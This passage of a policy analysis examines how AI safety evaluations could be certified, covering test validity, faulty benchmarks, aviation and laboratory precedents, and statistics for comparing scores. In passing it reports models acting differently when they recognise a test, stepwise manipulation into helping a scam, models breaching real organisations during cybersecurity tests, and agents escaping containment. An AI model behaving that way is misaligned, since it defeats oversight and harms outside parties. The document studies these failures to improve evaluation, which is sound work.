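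Finally, having a licensor choose the evaluator gives the industry a new institution to influence. Developers may employ most of the people the licensor wants to hire, and they can lobby the politicians who appoint its leaders. Thomas's independent majority and his levy on computing would help the licensor resist pressure from companies. They would help less against a government that wanted to punish an evaluator for an inconvenient finding, so evaluators should be able to appeal the loss of a licence in court.

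A licensing authority could also be reluctant to revoke a licence even without any lobbying. If four licensed evaluators share 15 releases a year, each handles nearly four. Revoking one licence raises the load on the others to five, and some releases will be late. The authority will be tempted to overlook poor work rather than explain the delay. It could make the threat of revocation more credible by suspending an evaluator only for the subjects it had failed in, and by paying government testers to stand by to fill the gap.

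## The case that certification is premature

Certifying B's programme, re-running its tests and licensing outsiders would each make it more likely that someone ran the tests properly, but none would help much if B's 200 questions don't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Many people who build and study evaluations think the field can't yet measure AI systems reliably. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey of American plans for outside assessment, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well, and that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems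 grow more complex. Developers have made similar admissions for years. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described many existing test suites as limited indicators of capability or safety. On this view, an authority should wait to certify evaluations until their measurements are good enough to be worth certifying.

### Whether the test measures the risk

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends examining an evaluation as scientists examine a research paper, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, which psychologists call the construct.

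HarmBench, a widely used safety test, is an example of how this can fail. Its prompts try to get a model to do something harmful, and the model passes by refusing. The overall score can be read as a measure of one trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Stewart, Botter and colleagues tested this reading in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), using the results of 81 models on 398 prompts. They held back a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. If models differed only in a general tendency to refuse, a single number for each model, together with the characteristics of each prompt, should have predicted the missing results well.

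The best version with one number per model had a prediction error of 0.322, while a version with three numbers had an error of 0.258. The three numbers covered direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

For example, one hypothetical model might comply only with the 100 harmful requests about copyright and refuse the rest. Another might refuse those 100 but comply with 100 others, including all 56 on chemical and biological harm. Both would score 75%, so a certifier could confirm the score exactly without learning which model is dangerous.

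Tests of dangerous capability have the same problem. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined ProtocolQA, a test in which models must find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. An attacker could look up the correct procedure, so it is unclear what the score shows about an attack. Ho and Berg think a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous because the tests leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. By mid-2025, models had surpassed expert scores on most of the public biology tests, so low scores, the more informative result, had become rare.

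Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only known risks that the designers had defined in advance. In 79%, the main result was a pass or fail rate, which ignores how bad each failure is. Only 36 tests distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used.

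### Whether the result holds outside the test

A result has external validity if it holds outside the conditions of the test. Even a test that measures the right thing can mislead if models behave differently elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". One of its main concerns is tests that send a model a single message. Its example, as Kumari recounts, is a user who wants to run a romance scam and gradually presents it as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. A model that would refuse an open request to help with a scam might help with each small step. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user over a whole conversation, and fails the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

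A certified failure rate can be accurate for single-message tests and still greatly understate how often conversations produce harmful answers. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of single messages. If each message in a ten-message conversation carried the same independent risk, about 18% of conversations would contain a harmful answer. The true figure could well be higher with a skilled manipulator, who uses each message to make the next more likely to succeed.

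The paper also gives an example of poor construct validity. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals, but Anthropic says that declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. An AI grader may pass an answer that contains harmful information because it also includes a warning, so Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts.

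A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which is one reason Anthropic was cautious about generalising from its simulated replay of a real cybersecurity incident. Developers can investigate such differences by comparing tests with real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one such comparison, which included models prone to "metagaming", or roughly, reasoning about what a test is looking for. Those models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised OpenAI. But models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

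A test can rank models correctly even if it misstates how often they misbehave in real use. Suppose model X ignores warnings in 20% of test cases and 8% of real ones, while model Y ignores them in 10% and 4%. The test correctly shows that Y is better than X, but an authority with a limit of 5% would wrongly fail Y. For another behaviour, the test could understate the real rate and let a dangerous model pass. Certificates usually depend on such limits, so they need tests that predict real rates as well as rank models correctly.

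### Benchmarks that turned out to be faulty

Some respected tests have had the more basic problem of containing many broken questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports from open-source projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

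Even so, many faults got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. The hidden tests often rejected correct solutions. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

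That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Other errors raised scores. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, evidently because they had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

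OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit's estimate that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The leading models' pass rate had reached 80.3%, but only roughly 70% of the tasks were sound, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones. This was possible partly because some hidden tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

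FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI, has had similar trouble. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The news aggregator backlist relays in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar.

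These audits show that careful expert review can miss a large share of faults, even in subjects where right and wrong answers are relatively easy to tell apart. All three audited tests measure capabilities, so the audits don't establish that tests of biological risk or harmful behaviour contain as many errors. But many safety tests are harder to grade, because someone has to judge whether an answer would help an attacker. Developers also keep some of them secret, for good reasons, which leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. Such tests probably don't have far fewer errors, but only audits of the same depth could show whether they do.

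Capability tests also have some direct bearing on safety. OpenAI uses such tests in decisions under its Preparedness Framework and acknowledges that flawed ones can misrepresent safety cases.

In a test of dangerous capability, faulty questions can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 20 of B's 200 questions have the wrong answer in the answer key, and B's model gets 60% of the other 180 right. It scores 108 out of 200, or 54%, and falls below the authority's threshold. Re-running the test with the same answer key wouldn't reveal the errors.

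### The harm an early certificate could do

The most obvious danger is false assurance. Readers who see B's 54% in a system card today know that the company graded itself and can discount the figure. If an authority certifies it, they may stop discounting it, even if the certifier never examined whether the questions relate to the risk. Yu and colleagues warn that concentrating on known risks can already create unwarranted confidence. A certificate could add to that confidence by leading insurers, customers and courts to give a weak result more weight.

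Certification could also freeze methods. Eighteen months after the release of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI announced that it was no longer a useful measure. If a regulator had written the benchmark into a standard in 2025, developers would have had to keep reporting scores that they knew meant little while the regulator amended the standard. If the regulator had then followed OpenAI's advice and adopted SWE-bench Pro, it would soon have needed another amendment.

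The third fear is that developers would choose tests because they are easy to certify. A multiple-choice quiz is easy to certify because it has fixed questions, automatic grading and clear records. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work takes far longer, depends on who takes part and cannot be repeated exactly. But it would probably reveal more about whether a model helps novices do that work. In 2025, Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets already made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A developer that needed a certificate before a launch would have another reason to rely on such question sets.

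So far, these are only predictions. The fear that a standard would freeze methods is the easiest to address, because a standard doesn't have to name particular tests. Preventing a drift towards easy tests is harder, because the standard would have to require some evidence from costly trials, and assessors would have to accept that such evidence is messy.

### The case for starting anyway

Other fields didn't wait for perfect methods. Accreditors, for example, offer laboratories a flexible scope. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the American rules for medical laboratories, inspectors examine staff, records and the accuracy of measurements. They leave it to clinical research to determine whether a substance in the blood is a good predictor of disease.

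A medical laboratory can check its equipment against a sample whose contents it knows, but AI evaluators have no equivalent reference for a model's ability to help attackers. This precedent therefore supports certifying that B can measure a score properly, but not what the score implies about danger.

A more urgent argument is that developers already base releases on these tests and will continue to whether or not anyone certifies them. The LessWrong forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often seem strong, indicate safety. Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are still among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which is mainly about users who are vulnerable because of their age, argues that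 the tools for outside evaluation exist in prototype but have not been integrated into an independent system of governance.

This is a good argument for more scrutiny, though not necessarily for a certificate. If B's claim is weak, certifying it could make matters worse. An authority could instead publish its criticisms of the claim, or require B to explain how its score supports its conclusion.

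An immature test can also be reason enough to add safeguards, but it is a much poorer reason to leave them off, because a needless safeguard usually does far less harm than a missing one. In 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model posed a serious weapons risk. Ho and Berg thought the evidence was limited but the decision largely justified. An authority that applied the same reasoning would treat B's 54% as one piece of evidence, not as permission to release the model with weak safeguards.

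Finally, certificates can be narrow and temporary. B's certificate could name the version of the test, cover only the model that B tested, and expire after six months or as soon as an audit finds serious faults in the questions. Under these terms, a certificate tied to SWE-bench Verified would have expired in February 2026. But people often remember that a company is certified and forget what the certificate covers.

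### Certifying results and certifying records

The immaturity of the science is a much stronger argument against some certificates than against others. The table lists four statements a certifier might make about B.

| Statement about B | What the certifier has to know | How strong the objection is |
|---|---|---|
| B kept complete records of every run | What complete records contain | Weak |
| B's staff can competently run and grade the tests in scope | What good practice looks like | Fairly weak, although experts still disagree about some methods |
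| The score of 54% is correct | Whether the questions, answer key and grading are sound | Moderate, because finding faults can take a long and expensive audit |
| The model is below the level of danger that the line represents | How scores relate to harm in the world | Strong |

A certifier can make the statement about records without settling any dispute over construct validity. Records are more valuable when methods are immature, because people will need to re-examine old results as they find faults. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro relied on saved attempts and traces of how models had failed. If B keeps every answer and a biologist later finds 20 errors in the answer key, B can correct its score within hours. Without the saved answers, B would have to repeat the test, which it could do only if it still had the same version of the model.

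Competence is a little harder to certify. OpenAI's engineers were presumably competent when they assembled SWE-bench Verified, but it contained many faulty problems. A certifier could ask whether B looks for such faults and corrects its scores when it finds them, but should not suggest that competent staff guarantee a good test.

A modest version of this approach is already in use. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about how an evaluation was run and about conflicts of interest. According to NPR, SecureBio reported in its AEF-1 disclosure that it had agreed to five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model and received four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment as a result. The disclosure gives readers a reason to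 be careful with the results, though it doesn't establish whether SecureBio's tests measure biological risk. An outside certifier could check most of the disclosure from emails and access logs.

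## Does a sound programme produce sound results? The record of delegated testing

The case for certifying B's programme assumes that a well-run programme nearly always reports correct scores. Supporters of result checks and of licensed evaluators doubt this, or doubt that a certifier can tell a well-run programme from one that only looks well run.

AI is too new to show whether a sound testing programme produces sound results, but regulators of aircraft, drugs and chemicals have relied on companies' own tests for decades. Most of the evidence about how that worked comes from investigations of failures, which show how delegated testing goes wrong but not how often.

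### How the FAA delegates its work

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets the safety rules. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, may by law delegate much of this work to qualified private parties. It delegates to companies through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme.

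Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), a company applies by listing the functions it wants to perform and showing that it has the staff, facilities and experience to perform them. It also submits a procedures manual, which covers how staff will carry out each function, what training they need, what records they will keep and how the company will audit itself. The FAA can't grant the authorisation until it has approved the manual.

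The employees who do the delegated work form an ODA unit inside the company. Boeing pays its unit members, but they legally represent the FAA when they make a delegated decision. The company must give them enough authority to do the job and protect them from conflicting duties and other interference. The FAA can reserve some findings for itself, and unit members can't issue an approval until the agency has made those findings.

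A team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees each company. According to the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) on its revised procedures, the team divides the company's system into eight elements, such as training, records and corrective action, and spends more time on the riskier ones. The team can inspect anything related to the delegated work at any time. The company has 48 hours to report a change that could affect its ability to meet the requirements, and the FAA can suspend or end the authorisation for any reason.

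AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* reports the Government Accountability Office's finding that manufacturers do more than 90% of the certification work on new aircraft and parts. The figure doesn't show who makes the most important decisions, since the FAA can make those itself.

When the FAA created ODA, it wrote that approvals by delegated organisations had matched its own in quality, and that the programme did not introduce "any type of self-certification" (FAA, 2005). Fourteen of the 36 commenters on the rule opposed it, and some wanted the agency to hire more inspectors instead.

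### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software Boeing had added because the aircraft's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

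The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how the FAA approved MCAS, a system it didn't understand. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They noted in their minutes that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A unit member agreed to the plan, and the investigators found no evidence that this person told the FAA.

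In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

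In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result with the FAA. Four members of the unit knew about it, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

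An inspector with access to all of Boeing's simulator records might have found this result, but re-running the tests Boeing had reported would not have uncovered it.

Unit members also had reason to stay quiet. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, and in a later draft survey, 43% of FAA respondents thought the agency delegated too much.

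In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached conclusions similar to those of the committee's report on the main points. Republicans on the committee had called that report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in this process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that unit members were adequately independent.

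### A programme that passed inspection

Supporters of programme certification can fairly reply that Boeing's programme wasn't sound. A sound one would have protected unit members from pressure and made them report the simulator result. On this view, the MAX case doesn't count against relying on sound programmes.

But an authority can be certain only that a programme passed inspection, as Boeing's had, not that it is sound. A 2015 audit, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, had already found that FAA inspectors and engineers lacked adequate guidance and tools for overseeing delegated companies. Readers would learn little from a certificate for B's programme if the certifier's inspectors also lacked adequate guidance and tools.

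Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that an organisation can comply fully with every safety process and still cause a catastrophe, because commercial pressure and a run of successes gradually change what its staff consider acceptable. They see the same danger at AI developers, which define, run and enforce their own evaluations. A developer's evaluators usually don't answer to a regulator that could withdraw their authority, as Boeing's unit members did. They examine three famous disasters, though, and acknowledge that these cases can't show how often such pressures end in failure.

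Competent people can approve a test plan that leaves out the most important test. After batteries caught fire on Boeing's 787, investigators found that FAA certification staff had not recognised that a short circuit in one cell could set off a chain reaction, according to AVweb. The FAA therefore approved the test plan Boeing had written without requiring a test for such a reaction. Repeating every test in the plan would have confirmed the results without revealing the danger, much as re-running B's 200 questions can't show that they are the wrong questions.

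A company can also influence the authority's own tests. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, during the work to return the MAX to service. An AI authority would face the same risk if it re-ran B's evaluation and B's engineers set up the harness.

### Why Congress kept delegation

Congress reformed the FAA's system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 but didn't end delegation. The agency could hardly have done the work alone. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at more than 40,000.

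Other aviation authorities delegate too. The EU's, for example, lets approved design organisations classify their own design changes as major or minor and approve the minor ones. After the crashes, the US transportation secretary appointed a special committee, which found in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective but also recommended improvements.

The 2020 act was mainly intended to make delegated staff more independent and better connected to the regulator. The FAA's new procedures prohibit interference with unit members. PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook* adds that unit members may contact the agency directly, and that the FAA approves the selection of unit members at aircraft manufacturers and assigns them advisers. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs.

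An AI authority could copy these measures without moving any tests out of the company. B's evaluators could have a named contact at the authority and a legal right to talk to them. Penalties for interference would need to be large. Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size, to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on unit members, according to HSToday.

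### Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It first tried to restore this authority in 2023, but the inspector general found that the plan had no objective criteria and that the case for the 787 was based on only three inspections, according to View from the Wing.

The second attempt was more like an experiment, because from September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" whichever of them had issued the certificates. It returned the task to Boeing on 20 July 2026.

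This is some of the most direct evidence that a company's inspectors can match the authority's. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the two, and the FAA's announcement gives no figures. The trial also covered only the last stage of production, when inspectors check a finished aircraft against an approved design. The MAX crashed because its design was dangerous, and the trial did not test Boeing's judgement about designs.

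An AI authority could alternate with a developer in the same way, but it would have far fewer cases to compare than there are at Boeing, which builds dozens of aircraft a month. Suppose the authority finds material faults in 10% of the evaluations it checks, and developers find them in 5% of those they check. Each side would have to check about 210 evaluations before the gap exceeded the usual 95% margin of error. The five developers in the earlier example together report 150 results a year, so the trial would take nearly three years. By then, most of the models and tests in it would be out of date.

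### Industrial Bio-Test and the rules that followed

Regulators of drugs and chemicals have gone further than the FAA in checking individual results as well as the programme that produced them, a practice they began after a fraud.

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was one of the largest American laboratories that tested drugs and pesticides on animals for manufacturers. In 1976, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration noticed oddities in an IBT report. Inspectors then found that the laboratory had fabricated data and failed to properly record animal deaths. Regulators judged roughly seven in ten of the IBT studies they audited to be invalid, and a jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud in 1983.

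Many of the finished reports had looked acceptable. The fraud became obvious only when someone compared them with the laboratory's raw data.

The FDA's rules on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which took effect in 1979, require every study to have a written protocol and a single director responsible for the study. The laboratory must keep the raw data, establish the identity and purity of the substance it tests, and, for all but short studies, keep a sample from each batch. It must also have a quality assurance unit that inspects work in progress and checks that the final report matches the raw data. The unit's members can't work on the studies they monitor.

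FDA inspectors usually inspect a laboratory's facility and audit particular studies in the same visit. They inspect the facility by looking at its equipment, procedures, training records and quality assurance, and they audit a study by comparing its protocol, raw data and final report. If the report lists nine rats with tumours, for instance, an inspector can check that number against the pathologist's notes on each animal. If a laboratory refuses to let inspectors in, the FDA won't consider its study in support of an application. The FDA can also disqualify a laboratory whose violations have damaged the validity of its studies.

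### Why the two inspections work better together

An audit of one study also tests the laboratory's programme, because many errors have causes that affect other studies. Suppose B has run 30 tests since the inspector's last visit, and the inspector audits three at random. If a faulty grading script spoiled ten of the 30, the inspector has a 72% chance of picking at least one of them. If the fault spoiled only one test, the chance of picking it is 10%. A few audits can therefore reveal a recurring fault fairly reliably, but will usually miss an isolated one.

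The facility inspection can then help find the cause. An inspector who discovers that the script marked 16 correct answers as wrong can ask who checked the script, which other tests used it, and why B's own quality assurance missed the error. Someone who only re-ran the test would know that 54% was wrong but not which of B's other scores to distrust.

GLP inspectors don't normally repeat a study, since a cancer study in rats, for example, takes about two years. An AI authority with the same version of the model could often repeat a question-and-answer test in hours. It could therefore do everything a GLP inspector does and also re-run the tests that looked most doubtful.

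GLP has not ended fraud. In the 1990s, American prosecutors won convictions against the head of Craven Laboratories, in Texas, for faking pesticide residue tests. Inspectors visit only occasionally, and a determined laboratory can forge its raw data as well as its report.

Good laboratory practice (GLP) rules also don't ensure that a study addresses the right question. In a dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, Pete Myers and other scientists argued in 2009 that regulators gave too much weight to industry studies because they complied with GLP, even though some used methods too insensitive to detect the relevant harms. Defenders of GLP answer that it was only meant to make data reliable, and that regulators set and judge test methods separately. Both points would apply to a GLP-style system for AI developers' own safety evaluations, where the choice of questions would also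 have to be judged separately.

### Misconfigured AI evaluations in 2026

AI developers' tests have recently harmed outsiders, a kind of failure that neither system was designed for. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed misconfigured evaluations in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April.

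The faults at the three companies concerned the scope of a test (which systems the model may attack), its isolation from real systems, and the oversight of contractors. The table shows which checks would probably have found each kind of fault. These are inferences from the nature of the faults, not findings by investigators.

| Fault | Programme inspection | Check of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The scope lets the model attack real systems | Would probably find it, if the inspector compared the written scope with the settings of an actual test | Transcripts would probably show it, but only afterwards |
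| The test is not properly isolated | Could miss it by reading documents; would probably find it by trying to reach outside systems from within the test | Transcripts or network records would probably show it, but only afterwards |
| Nobody checks a contractor's work | Would probably find it by asking who approved the contractor's configuration | Would reveal the consequences but probably not the cause |

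For these faults, inspecting the programme has a clear advantage because it can happen before the test, while checking a result can't prevent harm the test has already done. Re-running the test could even cause more harm, because a model that attacked a real organisation the first time might do it again if the authority used the same settings.

Re-checking the score might not reveal the problem either. A model that breaks into the wrong system has still shown that it can break into systems, so its score may be about right. The score could also be too high, if the model used an unintended internet connection to look up the answers, or too low, if it used up its budget on the wrong target and failed a task it could have completed.

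Licensed outside evaluators wouldn't necessarily do better. A contractor is already an outsider, and the developer may know less about the contractor's configuration than about its own. An authority that moved B's cybersecurity tests to a licensed evaluator would have to inspect the evaluator's isolation as carefully as it would have inspected B's.

A correct configuration may not be enough to contain a model, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI found that the agents escaped containment by chaining several exploits, according to Barkett and colleagues. An inspector with a checklist could find a connection that someone forgot to close, but probably not a route that nobody knew existed. To find such a route, the authority would need people or other AI models to try to break out of the test environment before the evaluated model runs in it.

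### Testing something that keeps changing

Both precedents depend on the tested object staying the same. Aircraft built to an FAA-approved design should all behave in much the same way. A chemical tested in 1985 has the same structure today, and a laboratory can check whether a new batch is as pure as the old one. AI models, by contrast, can change before and after release.

GLP's rules on identifying substances and keeping samples offer a partial solution. B could record the exact version it tested and store a copy of the weights, along with the system prompt, filters and harness. An auditor could then reproduce the 54% result a year later, but this wouldn't show that the result applied to the next version.

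The FAA's mistakes on the 737 MAX involved a system that was still changing. Boeing made that system, MCAS, more powerful in 2016, and some of the officials making decisions about it did not know. The Department of Transportation's inspector general recommended that the FAA update its rule on changes to existing aircraft models to cover new technology, and still lists the recommendation as open more than five years later. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft, so an AI authority would constantly face a problem that the FAA has not yet solved.

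The authority could require B to repeat a fixed test on every new version, however small the change, rather than rely on the developer to say which changes matter. Reusing the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the old version answered 108 of the 200 questions correctly, and the new one correctly answers 12 that the old one missed but misses two that the old one got right. The score rises from 54% to 59%. If each of the 14 changed answers were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time. With a new set of 200 questions, a five-point rise would be well within the margin of error.

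B would then have to explain the rise, and the authority could ask for a fuller evaluation before release. The authority would again have to keep some questions secret, and it would miss any change that affected only dangers the test doesn't cover, as the FAA missed the danger of the 787's battery.

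## Why the same test gives different results at different developers

Suppose an authority has certified A's and B's programmes, re-run both tests, and confirmed A's score of 62% and B's score of 54%. A and B may still have run the test differently, so A's model may not know more hazardous biology than B's, and A may not be the only one that needs stronger safeguards. To compare models or hold every developer to one threshold, the authority has to know how much of the eight-point gap comes from the models themselves.

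### Whether the gap could be luck

Chance is the simplest explanation. If A and B each drew their 200 questions separately, the gap has a 95% margin of error of about 9.6 points either way. The true difference could be anywhere from nearly 18 points in A's favour to almost two in B's.

The margin is narrower if both developers asked the same 200 questions, because an easy or hard set then affects both scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the difference in this paired case as √(*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*), where *a* and *b* are the standard errors of the two scores (3.4 and 3.5 points) and *r* is the correlation between the models' results across the questions. *r* is high when both models do badly on the same questions and well on the others. If *r* is 0.5, the standard error of the difference drops from 4.9 points to 3.5 and the margin drops from 9.6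 to 6.8, which is smaller than the eight-point gap.

The comparison is more precise when the models disagree on fewer questions. Suppose B's model got 33 questions wrong that A's got right, and A's got 17 wrong that B's got right. On the other 150, both models were right or both were wrong, so those questions don't help to separate them. This gap of 16 questions exceeds its margin of error as long as the models disagree on no more than 66 of the 200. Two models whose results were unrelated would disagree on about 98, which is too many for a gap of this size to exceed the margin.

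To do this calculation, the authority needs the results for each question. It can't work them out from the two totals in the system cards.

Published margins are also often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the true margins are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. One common mistake is to treat related questions as independent. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. If the 200 biology questions covered 50 procedures with four questions each, and a model always got all four right or all four wrong, the paired margin would double to almost 14 points. Scores also vary between runs, and *evalci* (2026),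 which describes a software library for such calculations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

All these margins reflect only which questions the developers happened to ask and how the models happened to answer, not the effect of the harness. Suppose A's harness lets the model check its work, and this adds ten points to the score the model would have got in B's harness. In B's harness, A's model would score 52%, two points below B's model. Pairing the questions or asking more of them would leave the misleading eight-point gap in place and make it look more trustworthy. With 20,000 shared questions, the margin would shrink to about 0.7 points, and the authority would be almost certain of a difference that A's harness had created. As long as A's model runs only in A's harness and B's only in B's, no calculation on the two sets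 of scores can separate the effects of the models from those of the harnesses.

### Different versions of the test and the model

Two developers can use the same name for different tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, has an easier version where the model picks a single correct answer and a harder one where it must identify all the correct answers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the scores of two OpenAI models on both versions. On the easier version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder one, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who compared o1's score on the easier version with o3's on the harder one would wrongly conclude that o1 was the stronger model.

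OpenAI said which version it had used, and SecureBio recommended the harder one only after OpenAI's report came out, so nobody had misreported anything. The two models may have tied because both scored about as high as the easier version allows. Correcting faulty questions causes a similar problem, because scores from before and after the correction come from different sets of questions.

The model can also come in several versions. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint (saved weights) of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably with fewer safeguards. If A tests a version like that and B tests the one it sells, B's lower score may mostly reflect refusals. Checkpoints taken a few weeks apart can differ too, as SecureBio found when an updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused requests that an earlier one had usually answered.

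Safeguards complicated the results when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. According to the Romanian news article *Cat de periculoase sunt informatiile transmise de ChatGPT*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave information about explosives and about weak points in sports arenas, but these answers did not reflect the behaviour of the public versions, which had extra filters. The models are now long out of date, but readers may still mistake a rival's test of what a less protected model knows for a finding about the product they use. Exchanging models also doesn't make results comparable if each company uses its own questions.

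### One model, two harnesses, one day

The clearest measurement of a harness's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The games don't test dangerous capabilities, but one organisation ran the same model on the same games in two harnesses.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which carries forward the notes a model saves. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, but they come from different reasoning settings, so the full results give a fairer comparison.

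| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

An authority couldn't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points, because the difference ranges from 36 to 80 points for this one model. The harness also matters more than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

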